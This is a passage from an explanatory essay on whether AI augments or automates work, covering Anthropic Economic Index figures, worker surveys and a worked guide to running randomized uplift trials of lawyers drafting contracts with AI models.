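| Data from | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not covered |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | Fell sharply |

The remaining chats fitted neither group. That probably explains why Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) gave slightly different figures for the first edition, 57 and 43 per cent, which add up to 100. The chat figures for February 2026 come from an unofficial summary, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

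Whether the augmentation share has risen or fallen depends on the starting point. Kulveit and colleagues mention that it has risen to 52 per cent from 47 per cent in 2025, but it has fallen by four points since January 2025. In the January edition, Anthropic interpreted the underlying trend as still towards automation, and thought the August data made that trend look faster than it was.

Some of the change may come from how the conversations were classified. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified the August conversations with two versions of Claude, which put the automation share at 49 and 45 per cent. The four-point fall between August and November is no larger than the difference between those two results, and Anthropic changed the classifier again between those two editions. The evidence for a rise in directive conversations during 2025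 is stronger, because the rise appeared with both versions.

Business customers used AI very differently from chat users in 2025, with about three-quarters of their use automated. Office work such as sorting email and processing invoices was a growing part of that use. The sharp fall in the automation share in February 2026 is hard to interpret. In *Learning curves*, the March edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that coding was moving out of chat and into Claude Code, its coding agent, which splits a job into many small API calls. The Index records each call separately, and a call from the middle of an agent's work may look like one step in a collaboration, so the automation share could fall while people delegated more. Anthropic also found that automated sales outreach and automated financial trading had each at least doubled their share of API use in three months.

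This migration can also distort the chat figures. Suppose 450 of 1,000 chats are automated, including 120 of the 200 about coding. If all 200 coding chats move to an agent that automates 180 of them, the automated share falls from 45 to 41 per cent in chat but rises to 51 per cent across both products. A steady split in chat is therefore weak evidence that delegation has stopped rising overall.

The newest edition, from June 2026, has no overall split in its main text. Anthropic (2026) explains that most use of Claude had been conversation a year earlier, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that an agent carries out. It instead compares products by rating, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides by itself. Claude Code averages 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork (an agent for office tasks). About two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more to Claude Code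 even for the same kind of work. When people produce a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contains one human prompt.

Better models explain only part of this. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's strongest class of model far more often, but when Anthropic compared only sessions with the mid-range Sonnet models, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Benchmarks score models, but people delegated quite different amounts to similar models depending on the product. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the product isn't necessarily the cause. Still, a developer that wanted more collaboration could probably get some by changing the product, even if the benchmarks stayed the same.

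### Why the shares are weak evidence about jobs

The Index classifies what happens in a conversation, which can be quite different from what happens to the user or to other workers. A lawyer might get a first draft with one instruction, then spend three hours rewriting it in a word processor. The Index would count that as automation, although the lawyer did most of the work. A sales manager might spend fifteen rounds refining a contract with Claude instead of sending it to the legal department. The Index would count that as augmentation, although a lawyer has lost the task.

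API records contain even less context. Each one is a single request and reply, so the Index can't show whether an employee later checked the result. In chat, only 46 per cent of conversations in November 2025 were for work, while 35 per cent were personal and 19 per cent were for coursework. A student who asks for an explanation raises the augmentation share without affecting anybody's job. The figures are also shares of a growing total, and they cover only one company's customers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the figures look, though it publishes the underlying data.

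For the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Users with more automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They may be right, if handing over tasks makes them more valuable, but Anthropic can't rule out that they are simply enthusiastic about AI. One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent.

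Hiring records and interviews with employers bear more directly on the question. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. If that is typical, replacement will be hard to detect in layoff counts, because the people affected were never hired. The companies also said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles around it, which is not clearly replacement or assistance.

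Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. Junior posts now make up a smaller share of technical hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

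Much of this delegation would count as automation under the Index's definitions, yet the employees who remain produce more. In a growing company, a smaller share of junior staff doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs, and Anthropic is too unusual to represent other employers. But AI could augment a firm's current staff while reducing its need for new hires, and this effect can't be detected by counting automated and augmented conversations.

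### Stated aims and finished products

OpenAI's charter sets a goal of systems that outperform people at most valuable work, while Sam Altman promised in May 2026 tools that augment and elevate people. These aims differ but can be compatible, since a system able to do a job needn't take it. However, an agent that drafts, checks and sends a contract would also fit both descriptions, because it would elevate the manager who gives the instruction while outperforming the lawyer who used to get the work. Statements broad enough to cover such an agent are poor evidence of what a company will build.

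AI coding products have become more autonomous, and at each stage a person makes fewer decisions per line of code. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021 and used an OpenAI model, suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Chatbots then wrote whole functions on request. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now take a description of a problem, edit the files, run the tests and try again, and they can work for hours.

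The move beyond autocomplete is what critics predicted, and it matches what coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench reward. But AI developers would also make this move if customers wanted to save programmers' time. Autocomplete came first partly because models in 2021 could do little more, so its early popularity doesn't show that developers chose augmentation and later abandoned it.

People are still involved in programming at Google DeepMind, even though the company has strong reasons to automate it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

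The 88 per cent covers too wide a range of involvement to measure augmentation. An engineer who designs a change with the model over an afternoon has contributed to it. An engineer who types a sentence and approves the result has perhaps contributed too, but the Economic Index would classify that use as directive and therefore as automation. The figure also counts changes, not people. If each engineer steers twice as many changes as before, the percentage can stay the same while the company needs half as many engineers for the same output.

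### Developers that set out to build collaborators

Some companies have made collaboration their founding purpose. When Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, the company said it would build systems that work with people instead of focusing solely on fully autonomous ones. It promised to measure "genuine value in the real world", but didn't name a test for this. Its first product, Tinker, lets developers customize AI models, whether to assist people or to replace them.

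The start-up humans&, whose founders include former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google, also says that AI should help people work together better. It raised $480 million in January 2026, within months of its founding and before it had a product. Investors supported both companies without a leaderboard for assistance, so benchmarks do not prevent every developer from aiming at it. The funding reflects investors' hopes and is not yet evidence that this aim leads to better assistants. Neither company offered a score at launch that customers could use to compare its work with a rival's.

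A research method called CollabLLM provides more to examine. Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft presented it in *CollabLLM* (2025). Training usually rewards a model for its next reply, which encourages it to guess what an unclear request means. CollabLLM rewards a reply for where the conversation is likely to end up:

1. The model proposes several possible replies to the user.
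2. For each one, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few more turns.
3. A grader scores the finished conversation for the quality of the result and the experience of the user, and deducts something for length.
4. Training makes the replies that led to the best conversations more likely.

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI for a supply contract without saying whether the price is fixed. If each reply is scored on its own, an immediate draft might get 60 marks (the numbers here are invented) and a question about the price would get none, so training on single replies favours guessing. Now suppose the scoring covers the whole conversation and deducts 5 marks for each further exchange. The immediate draft needs two more exchanges of corrections to reach 75, which leaves 65 after deductions. Asking about the price leads to a draft worth 85 after one more exchange, which leaves 80.

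In tests with simulated users on writing, coding and mathematics, CollabLLM raised task performance by an average of 18.5 per cent over the baselines, and an AI judge's ratings of interactivity by 46.3 per cent. When 201 people wrote documents with the models, CollabLLM increased their satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. The experiment compared AI assistants only with one another, so it can't measure how much they help people compared with working without AI. The underlying model was also small by current standards.

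CollabLLM uses a simulated user, which lets developers grade how well a model assists people as easily and as often as they grade its solo work, as long as the simulated user behaves enough like a real person.

Ordinary products have also changed in ways that favour collaboration. Anthropic suggests that Claude's memory and its new tools for creating files and customizing workflows may have helped augmentation overtake automation again in late 2025. Anthropic measures progress here by the augmentation share, which has the faults described above.

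How people use a model can matter, as well as how its developer trained it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) on creative work. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the first draft, because they stuck too closely to it. Experienced Claude users seem to have learned to delegate less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that they are 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to simply hand over an instruction and, after adjusting for the task, model and country, about 4 points more likely to succeed. However, Claude judged whether users succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it, which would make the remaining experienced users look more skilled.

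### What 1,500 workers want

Workers want AI to do more than assist them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Yijia Shao and colleagues including Brynjolfsson, presents the WORKBank survey of 1,500 American workers, which covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. After a recorded mini-interview about their work, participants rated tasks in their own occupations on two scales from 1 to 5: how much they wanted AI to automate the task, and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. On the involvement scale, 1 means that AI does everything, 3 is an equal partnership and 5 means that a human remains essential. AI experts separately judged what the technology could do.

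Workers favoured automation for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, even after thinking about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Tax preparers were very keen to hand over appointment scheduling, while editors wanted to keep writing themselves. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1 per cent of tasks.

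An equal partnership with AI was workers' most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. So there is demand for the kind of AI that team evaluations would reward, but also for agents that do tedious tasks unaided. A benchmark that tested AI alone on appointment scheduling and record-keeping would push developers towards automation that many workers would welcome.

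Shao and colleagues compared these wishes with what start-ups were building. They matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks, and found that 41 per cent of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to see automated. They describe this as a mismatch, and it is one for those workers. But the other 59 per cent were to tasks that workers were more willing to see automated, even though workers favoured automation for less than half of all tasks. The start-ups therefore don't seem to have chosen tasks against workers' wishes, though they could have followed those wishes more closely.

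Haupt and colleagues used WORKBank to audit older benchmarks. They derived demand for augmentation from how much human involvement workers want to keep. A weakness of this measure is that an editor who rates that a 5 may want either a better assistant or no assistant at all.

The survey dates from early 2025, and workers who have used agents since then may have changed their minds in either direction. Claude users gave similarly mixed answers in 2026, when Anthropic asked what they hoped an AI economy would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work in which people collaborate with AI or still have careers that matter, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the drudgery, so some must have hoped for both. These respondents are far from typical workers, since about 30 per cent have computing or mathematical jobs and only 12 per cent are women.

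Asking about one task at a time also misses the combined effect of the answers. A paralegal might have a good reason to hand over each of several tasks, such as filing, scheduling and document searches. If the firm took away every task the paralegal was happy to give up, it could eliminate the job without the paralegal ever having asked for that.

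## How to run an evaluation of people working with AI

A law firm can find out which AI model would help its lawyers most by having them draft contracts with each model and marking the results. It can't learn this from counts of automated conversations, and a leaderboard that scores models working alone may rank them in the wrong order. Researchers call a trial like the firm's an uplift study. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so the groups differ only by chance, apart from the help they get.

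### The decision

The right comparison depends on what the firm has to decide:

- To choose between two models, it should compare lawyers using one with lawyers using the other.
- To decide whether to buy a model at all, it should compare lawyers using the model with lawyers using their present tools.
- To decide whether lawyers should go on drafting contracts, it should compare lawyers using the model with the model alone.

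The firm should also decide in advance how large a difference would change its decision. If a model would have to add six marks out of 100 to justify its extra price, a one-mark gain is no reason to buy it, even if the gain is statistically significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which gives 33 guidelines for these trials, recommends setting that threshold and registering the analysis plan before collecting data. The guidelines draw on long experience in medicine and economics, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials.

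A one-day trial with beginners can measure only how well people do with AI now, not how well they would do after a few years of practice. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and one complained that people confuse the two.

### The participants and the interface

The best participants are the people whose work the decision affects, so the firm should test its own lawyers. Outside evaluators often can't afford this. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. The evaluator should record participants' legal experience and skill with AI beforehand, then randomize within groups of similar people. Otherwise, one model might look better because more of the experienced users happened to get it.

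The evaluator has to decide what the interface allows, such as whether the model can search old contracts and whether the lawyer can interrupt it halfway through a draft. Lawyers without AI should have the same interface with the AI features switched off. If the AI group also gets a better text editor, the trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the editor.

An AI model can change during a trial, which a drug normally doesn't. One interviewed researcher noticed that a model had begun refusing requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. A developer can prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version. If it won't, the evaluator should run both groups over the same dates, so that an update doesn't affect one group more than the other.

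People in the group without AI may use it anyway, since most of them carry it on their phones. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules. Dropping everyone who confesses could bias the results, because people who cheat may be the ones who find the task hardest. The 33 guidelines therefore recommend that the main analysis keep all participants in their assigned groups, and that a second analysis account for who actually used AI.

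### The time and computing budgets

A team can produce better work by spending more of the person's time or more computing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the trade-off with a production function, which economists use to relate a firm's output to its machinery and labour:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the quality of the finished work, K is the computing budget, L is minutes of human time and i is the model under test. Computing is usually counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The three baselines come from the same function:

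- the person alone: fᵢ(0, L)
- the model alone: fᵢ(K, 0)
- the team: fᵢ(K, L)

Uplift is fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(0, L), the amount by which the team beats the person alone. The person's contribution is fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(K, 0), the amount by which the team beats the model alone. Synergy requires both to be positive.

The value of an extra minute of human time is ∂fᵢ/∂L, the rise in quality from one more minute when computing stays the same. An evaluator can estimate it by giving lawyers different time limits. With invented marks for two models, the results might be:

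| Lawyer's time per contract | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 65 |
| 30 minutes | 72 | 73 |
| 60 minutes | 73 | 78 |
| 120 minutes | 74 | 80 |

With model B, the first half-hour adds eight marks, or about 0.27 a minute, and the last hour adds two, or about 0.03 a minute. If a lawyer's time costs £1 a minute, the firm pays £60 for those last two marks, which might be worthwhile for a major deal but not for a routine one. If marks rise steadily over the first half-hour, model A is better for a lawyer who can spend less than 25 minutes on each contract, and model B for one who can spend more. A leaderboard of team scores would therefore need to include the time limit.

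Token counts can mislead when models differ in price or split text differently, so a buyer should compare models at equal cost. The function also leaves out who the person is, even though two lawyers with the same model and two hours each may produce very different contracts.

### The scoring rule

The markers should not know who or what drafted a contract, and they should use the same marking guide for lawyers, models and teams. At least two people should mark the same sample of contracts to check that they agree. The evaluator should record time and cost as well as quality, and report very expensive mistakes separately.

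Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring three things: the quality and efficiency of the team's work, the effects on the person (such as learning, mental effort and a sense of control), and how smoothly the two work together. They would weight these differently for different kinds of collaboration. If a model drafts and a lawyer edits later, the important measures are how much the editing improves the draft and how easy the draft is to revise. If a model acts and a person supervises, the more important measures are how many errors the person catches and how long they can stay attentive.

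The tasks should be as close as possible to the real work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. In a much larger trial in a physical laboratory, novices with AI did not complete significantly more of the work than novices without it.

Partial credit can also keep a trial from failing when the whole task is too hard. *Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into subtasks to analyse a person's exchanges with a model. An evaluator might mark a contract's price terms, liability clauses and termination terms separately, which would also show where the lawyer had helped.

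### The comparison groups

Testing people with every new version of a model would be far too slow. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three tiers of evaluation:

1. Test the model alone to screen for basic ability, which is fast and cheap.
2. Test it with a substitute for the person, such as a simulated user, while developing ways for people to work with it.
3. Test it with real people when it is close to release, or when nobody has yet measured how well teams do in that field.

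For the third tier, they outline a trial on real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source software projects. It would have four groups:

- programmers working alone
- AI working alone
- programmers and AI working together at the same time
- programmers and AI taking turns, for example with the programmer reviewing finished work

The trial would measure how many issues each group resolved, how long they took and whether reviewers accepted the code. It would also record how often programmers were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and test their skill without AI before and after the trial. Comparing the two mixed groups could show that a disappointing team score came from the way of working rather than the model. The trial is a proposal, and Kulveit and colleagues report no results from it.

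The group working without AI may be the hardest to fill, as METR found when developers declined to take part or held back tasks. Asking each participant to do one short task without AI is easier than asking them to give it up for half their work.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose the firm gives lawyers two hours per contract, so the marks are those in the bottom row of the earlier table:

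| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | 50 | 50 |
| Model alone | 70 | 65 |
| Team | 74 | 80 |
| Uplift | 24 | 30 |
| Lawyer's contribution | 4 | 15 |

Model A wins by five marks when the models work alone, but model B wins by six when lawyers use them. The firm needs enough lawyers to distinguish a real six-mark gap from luck. If different lawyers use each model, the number needed in each group is

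n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here δ, the gap to detect, is 6, and σ, the standard deviation of the marks, is assumed to be 20. A z₁ of 1.96 limits the chance of detecting a gap when the models are equally good to 5 per cent. A z₂ of 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 6-mark gap if it exists. The result is about 175 lawyers per group.

The firm can manage with far fewer if every lawyer uses both models, on different contracts and in random order. A good lawyer will tend to score well with both, so comparing each lawyer's two marks removes much of the variation between lawyers. If ρ is the correlation between the two marks, the number of lawyers is

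n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

The firm needs about 53 lawyers in total if the correlation is 0.7 and about 123 if it is 0.3, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation is worthwhile. A weakness of this design is that lawyers may carry habits learned from one model over to the other. Random order stops this from consistently favouring either model, but it doesn't remove the effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI. That would raise the numbers to about 296 lawyers per group, or 89 if each uses both models. The stricter limit makes sense for a public ranking that many buyers will trust. A firm choosing between two subscriptions can accept 5 per cent, because it can switch later if it made the wrong choice.

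The trial also needs many different contracts. If all 53 lawyers drafted the same two, the firm would learn only which model was better for those two. Riedl and Weidmann show why this can matter by reanalysing an older experiment in which people with AI advice had beaten both people alone and the AI alone on three sets of questions. When they treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the result held for two sets but not for the third, which tested logical reasoning.

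### What the trial would cost

Suppose a firm wants to compare contracts drafted by lawyers alone, lawyers with model A and lawyers with model B. It also has each model draft a set of contracts alone. A lawyer's time costs £60 an hour, each contract takes two hours to draft, and marking a contract costs another £60.

| | Different lawyers in each group | Each lawyer works all three ways |
|---|---|---|
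| Lawyers | 525 | 53 |
| Contracts involving a lawyer | 525 | 159 |
| Lawyers' time | £63,000 | £19,080 |
| Marking those contracts | £31,500 | £9,540 |
| Marking the models' own contracts | £21,000 | £6,360 |
| Total | £115,500 | £34,980 |

Recruitment, software and analysis would add to both totals, but a firm with a few hundred lawyers could probably still afford the smaller trial, and an AI developer could easily afford either. A small firm would have to rely on published results or share a trial with similar firms.

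A trial of this size can compare the two models but might not settle whether lawyers improve on model A. They add only four marks to its score, and with 175 contracts from each side, the trial would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting that difference. A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence that lawyers added nothing.

### Larger trials

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

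*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding trial than the one with contracts. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions available. Together they worked more than 22,000 hours, compared with 318 in the smaller contract trial.

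The researchers blocked AI on the control group's devices and network, and only four of the 76 people later reported using it to help them study. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on, so the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, which suggests a modest benefit that the completion rates didn't show. The AI group also received new models that Anthropic and OpenAI released during the trial, so the result doesn't measure the effect of any single model.

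*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues from a small pilot that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work instead of seeking statistical power. Detailed observation is the better use of ten participants, and it can reveal problems that an average would hide. But a firm choosing between two models needs to know which is better and how likely that judgment is to be wrong, and ten descriptions can't provide that.

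### When the person is only decoration

A lawyer who submits model A's draft without reading it still shows an uplift of 20 marks. Warning signs that this is happening are a team score close to the model's solo score and final contracts that hardly differ from the model's drafts. Every team evaluation should therefore also test the model alone on the same briefs.

Evaluators can also look at the tasks the model gets wrong by itself. In the latest version of their analysis, Riedl and Weidmann find that people working with a chatbot improved even on questions the chatbot couldn't solve alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. But in the older experiment, where people received advice they couldn't reply to, people with the AI's advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong.

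Another test replaces the person with a second model. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), a person guides an AI model as it recreates a visual layout, and in a separate condition another AI model guides it with the same instructions. If a firm ran this test on contract work and the scores stayed the same, the lawyer would have contributed nothing that a second model couldn't.

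*CentaurEval* (2025) tries to prevent the problem by using coding tasks that the best agents can't finish alone and that would take a person too long by hand. This is a good way to compare models as collaborators, because both partners have something to do. But it leaves out the tasks that AI can already do, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a job needs people. A firm making that decision should test a random sample of its ordinary contracts, and accept the result if lawyers add nothing to some of them.

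### When the result depends on who took part

Two trials of the same model may disagree because their participants differ. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38 per cent of the variation in people's ability to work with AI is unrelated to their ability to work alone. The evaluator should therefore test participants on both abilities beforehand with a few short tasks, then check whether the models rank in the same order for stronger and weaker AI users.

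Checking this properly takes a much larger trial. The 33 guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of people takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself. For the contract trial with separate groups, that would mean about 700 lawyers per group. Most evaluators will have to settle for describing their participants carefully and limiting their claims to similar people. The guidelines offer a template for such claims, and the firm's result might read:

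> Among commercial lawyers at this firm, using model B instead of model A for two-hour contract drafts raised marks by 6 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.2). Claims about other lawyers or other kinds of work would need further evidence.

Training everyone before the trial, as Hong and colleagues did, reduces differences in skill, but the result then applies to people who have had that training. A firm that doesn't plan to train its lawyers should not train the participants.

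### When simulated users behave unlike people

Simulated users tend to be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks. The simulated customers gave all their information early, rarely seemed confused and didn't push back when the agent made mistakes. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

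Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulated user resembles real ones. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Newer models may do better, but among the models tested, those with greater general ability were not reliably more realistic.

The choice of simulated user can also change a ranking. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulated customers least resembled real customers who spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned on simulated customers could serve those speakers worse without the developer noticing.

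*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why it isn't enough for simulated users to reasonably resemble real ones. It cites a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which AI models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. A developer who trusted simulated users could therefore spend months on a feature that makes no difference to real ones.

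Hullman and colleagues consider simulation useful for finding faults in a planned study and choosing what to test. For firm conclusions, they recommend correcting the simulated results with a sample of real people. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected score = average simulated score on all tasks + average of (real − simulated) on the shared tasks

Suppose simulated lawyers working with model B average 86 marks over 1,000 briefs. On 50 of those briefs, real lawyers average 79 and the simulated lawyers average 85. The corrected score is 86 + (79 − 85) = 80.

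The saving depends on how well the simulation predicts people's results on individual briefs. If real and simulated marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, a very large number of simulated runs reduces the number of real lawyers needed by about 40 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, this simple method saves nothing. An evaluator should measure the correlation in a pilot before planning a smaller trial.

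### When short-term gains hide lost skill or over-reliance

A lawyer may draft better contracts with AI this month and be worse at spotting a bad clause next year. A trial that lasts an afternoon can't detect this decline. Kulveit and colleagues would test participants on unfamiliar problems without AI, both before and after they use it.

The unaided test needs a comparison group, because people improve with practice even without AI. Suppose lawyers who use AI for six months go from 60 marks to 58 on the test, while similar lawyers without it go from 60 to 63. The AI users have lost only two marks, but they are probably five marks below where they would have been without AI. A firm might accept that loss if AI is always available, but not if it relies on those lawyers to check the AI's work.

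Over-reliance can show up sooner. An evaluator can put known errors into some of the model's drafts, such as a clause that names the wrong country's law, and count how many the lawyers miss. The evaluator should also count how often the lawyers reject good suggestions, since a lawyer who rejects everything will catch every error but get no help from the model. The contracts must never reach a client, and the evaluator should tell participants about the errors afterwards.

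If lawyers miss too many errors, the firm could try an interface that makes them check the riskiest clauses before submitting, then repeat the test. The 33 guidelines recommend naming harms such as missed errors before the trial starts, looking for them in both groups and reporting all of them, including those that aren't statistically significant.

### When recordings help to automate the work

Team evaluations produce detailed records of experts at work. A transcript in which a lawyer rejects a clause, explains why and rewrites it can help researchers study collaboration, but a developer could also use it to train a model to draft without the lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to publish annotated logs of successful and failed sessions. This would help researchers build better AI collaborators, but it could also speed up the replacement that Kulveit and colleagues hope to avoid.

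Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model was trained on recordings from an evaluation. One test is to record lawyers working on half of a set of briefs and keep the other half secret. If later models, working alone, improve by 12 marks on the recorded half but by only 4 on the secret half, the recordings were probably in their training data. The test can miss a model that learned general drafting skills from the recordings, because such a model would improve on both halves.

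The main remedy is for the evaluator and the developer to sign a contract before the trial that sets out who keeps the recordings, whether anyone may train on them and when to delete them. Participants should know these terms before they agree to take part. For studies with security risks, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested publishing a summary and giving approved researchers access to the details. The same arrangement would suit recordings of people's work, although it makes results harder for others to check. A firm that wants to train on the recordings to automate the task should say so and pay participants accordingly.

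### Judging teams over months

In March 2026, an essay in MIT Technology Review proposed judging people and AI together over months instead of on isolated tasks. AInauten News' *AI benchmarks are broken. Here's what we need instead* summarizes the essay's complaint that contests between AI and individual people don't capture how AI performs in complex workplaces. A longer evaluation could detect lost skills, delayed mistakes and changes in how colleagues divide the work, which a two-hour test misses.

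It would also be harder to interpret, because the model will probably change, people will get better at using it, and colleagues will share what they learn. A firm could reduce some of these problems by introducing the AI in stages. If it chose half its offices at random to start in January and the rest in July, it could compare the two halves for six months without denying anyone the tool permanently. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considers staged releases an underused opportunity, since companies often introduce products this way already.

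Randomizing whole offices stops lawyers in the same office from passing AI advice to a comparison group next door, but it makes the trial less precise because colleagues' results tend to be alike. The required number of lawyers grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c

where m is the number of lawyers in each office and c is the correlation between colleagues' marks. With 20 lawyers per office and a correlation of only 0.05, the firm would need almost twice as many lawyers. A months-long trial is therefore most practical for large employers and for developers with many business customers.

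### Who publishes team scores

No leading AI developer or government body appears to regularly publish scores for teams of people and AI doing ordinary work yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which promotes these "centaur evaluations", says its own are still in preparation. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says good data on people working with AI don't exist and proposes four kinds of inexpensive experiment to collect some.

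*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data science competition in October 2025, in which 29 teams with a total of 80 people could use any AI tools they liked. The organizers then ran AI systems alone on the same problems to see where they would have ranked. A competition is a cheap way to recruit skilled people, but more than 400 people had registered, so those who finished were probably unusually able or determined. Since everyone could use AI, the competition also can't measure how much AI improved people's performance.

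Developers do publish uplift results when they are worried about misuse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which found that adding GPT-4 to internet access gave at most a mild benefit on tasks related to biological threats. It also lists a trial of two Anthropic models, in which people's results improved by a factor of 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4. The second trial compares models by how much they help people, and a law firm needs the same kind of comparison for contract work.

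Reports on misuse trials are often too brief to be good templates, partly for security reasons. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports can fail to specify whether participants had a day or a week. Three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews were not expected to be published. Trials of contract drafting or accounting would rarely raise the same security concerns. Developers could therefore publish the time limits, the participants' experience and all three baselines alongside the solo scores in their launch announcements.
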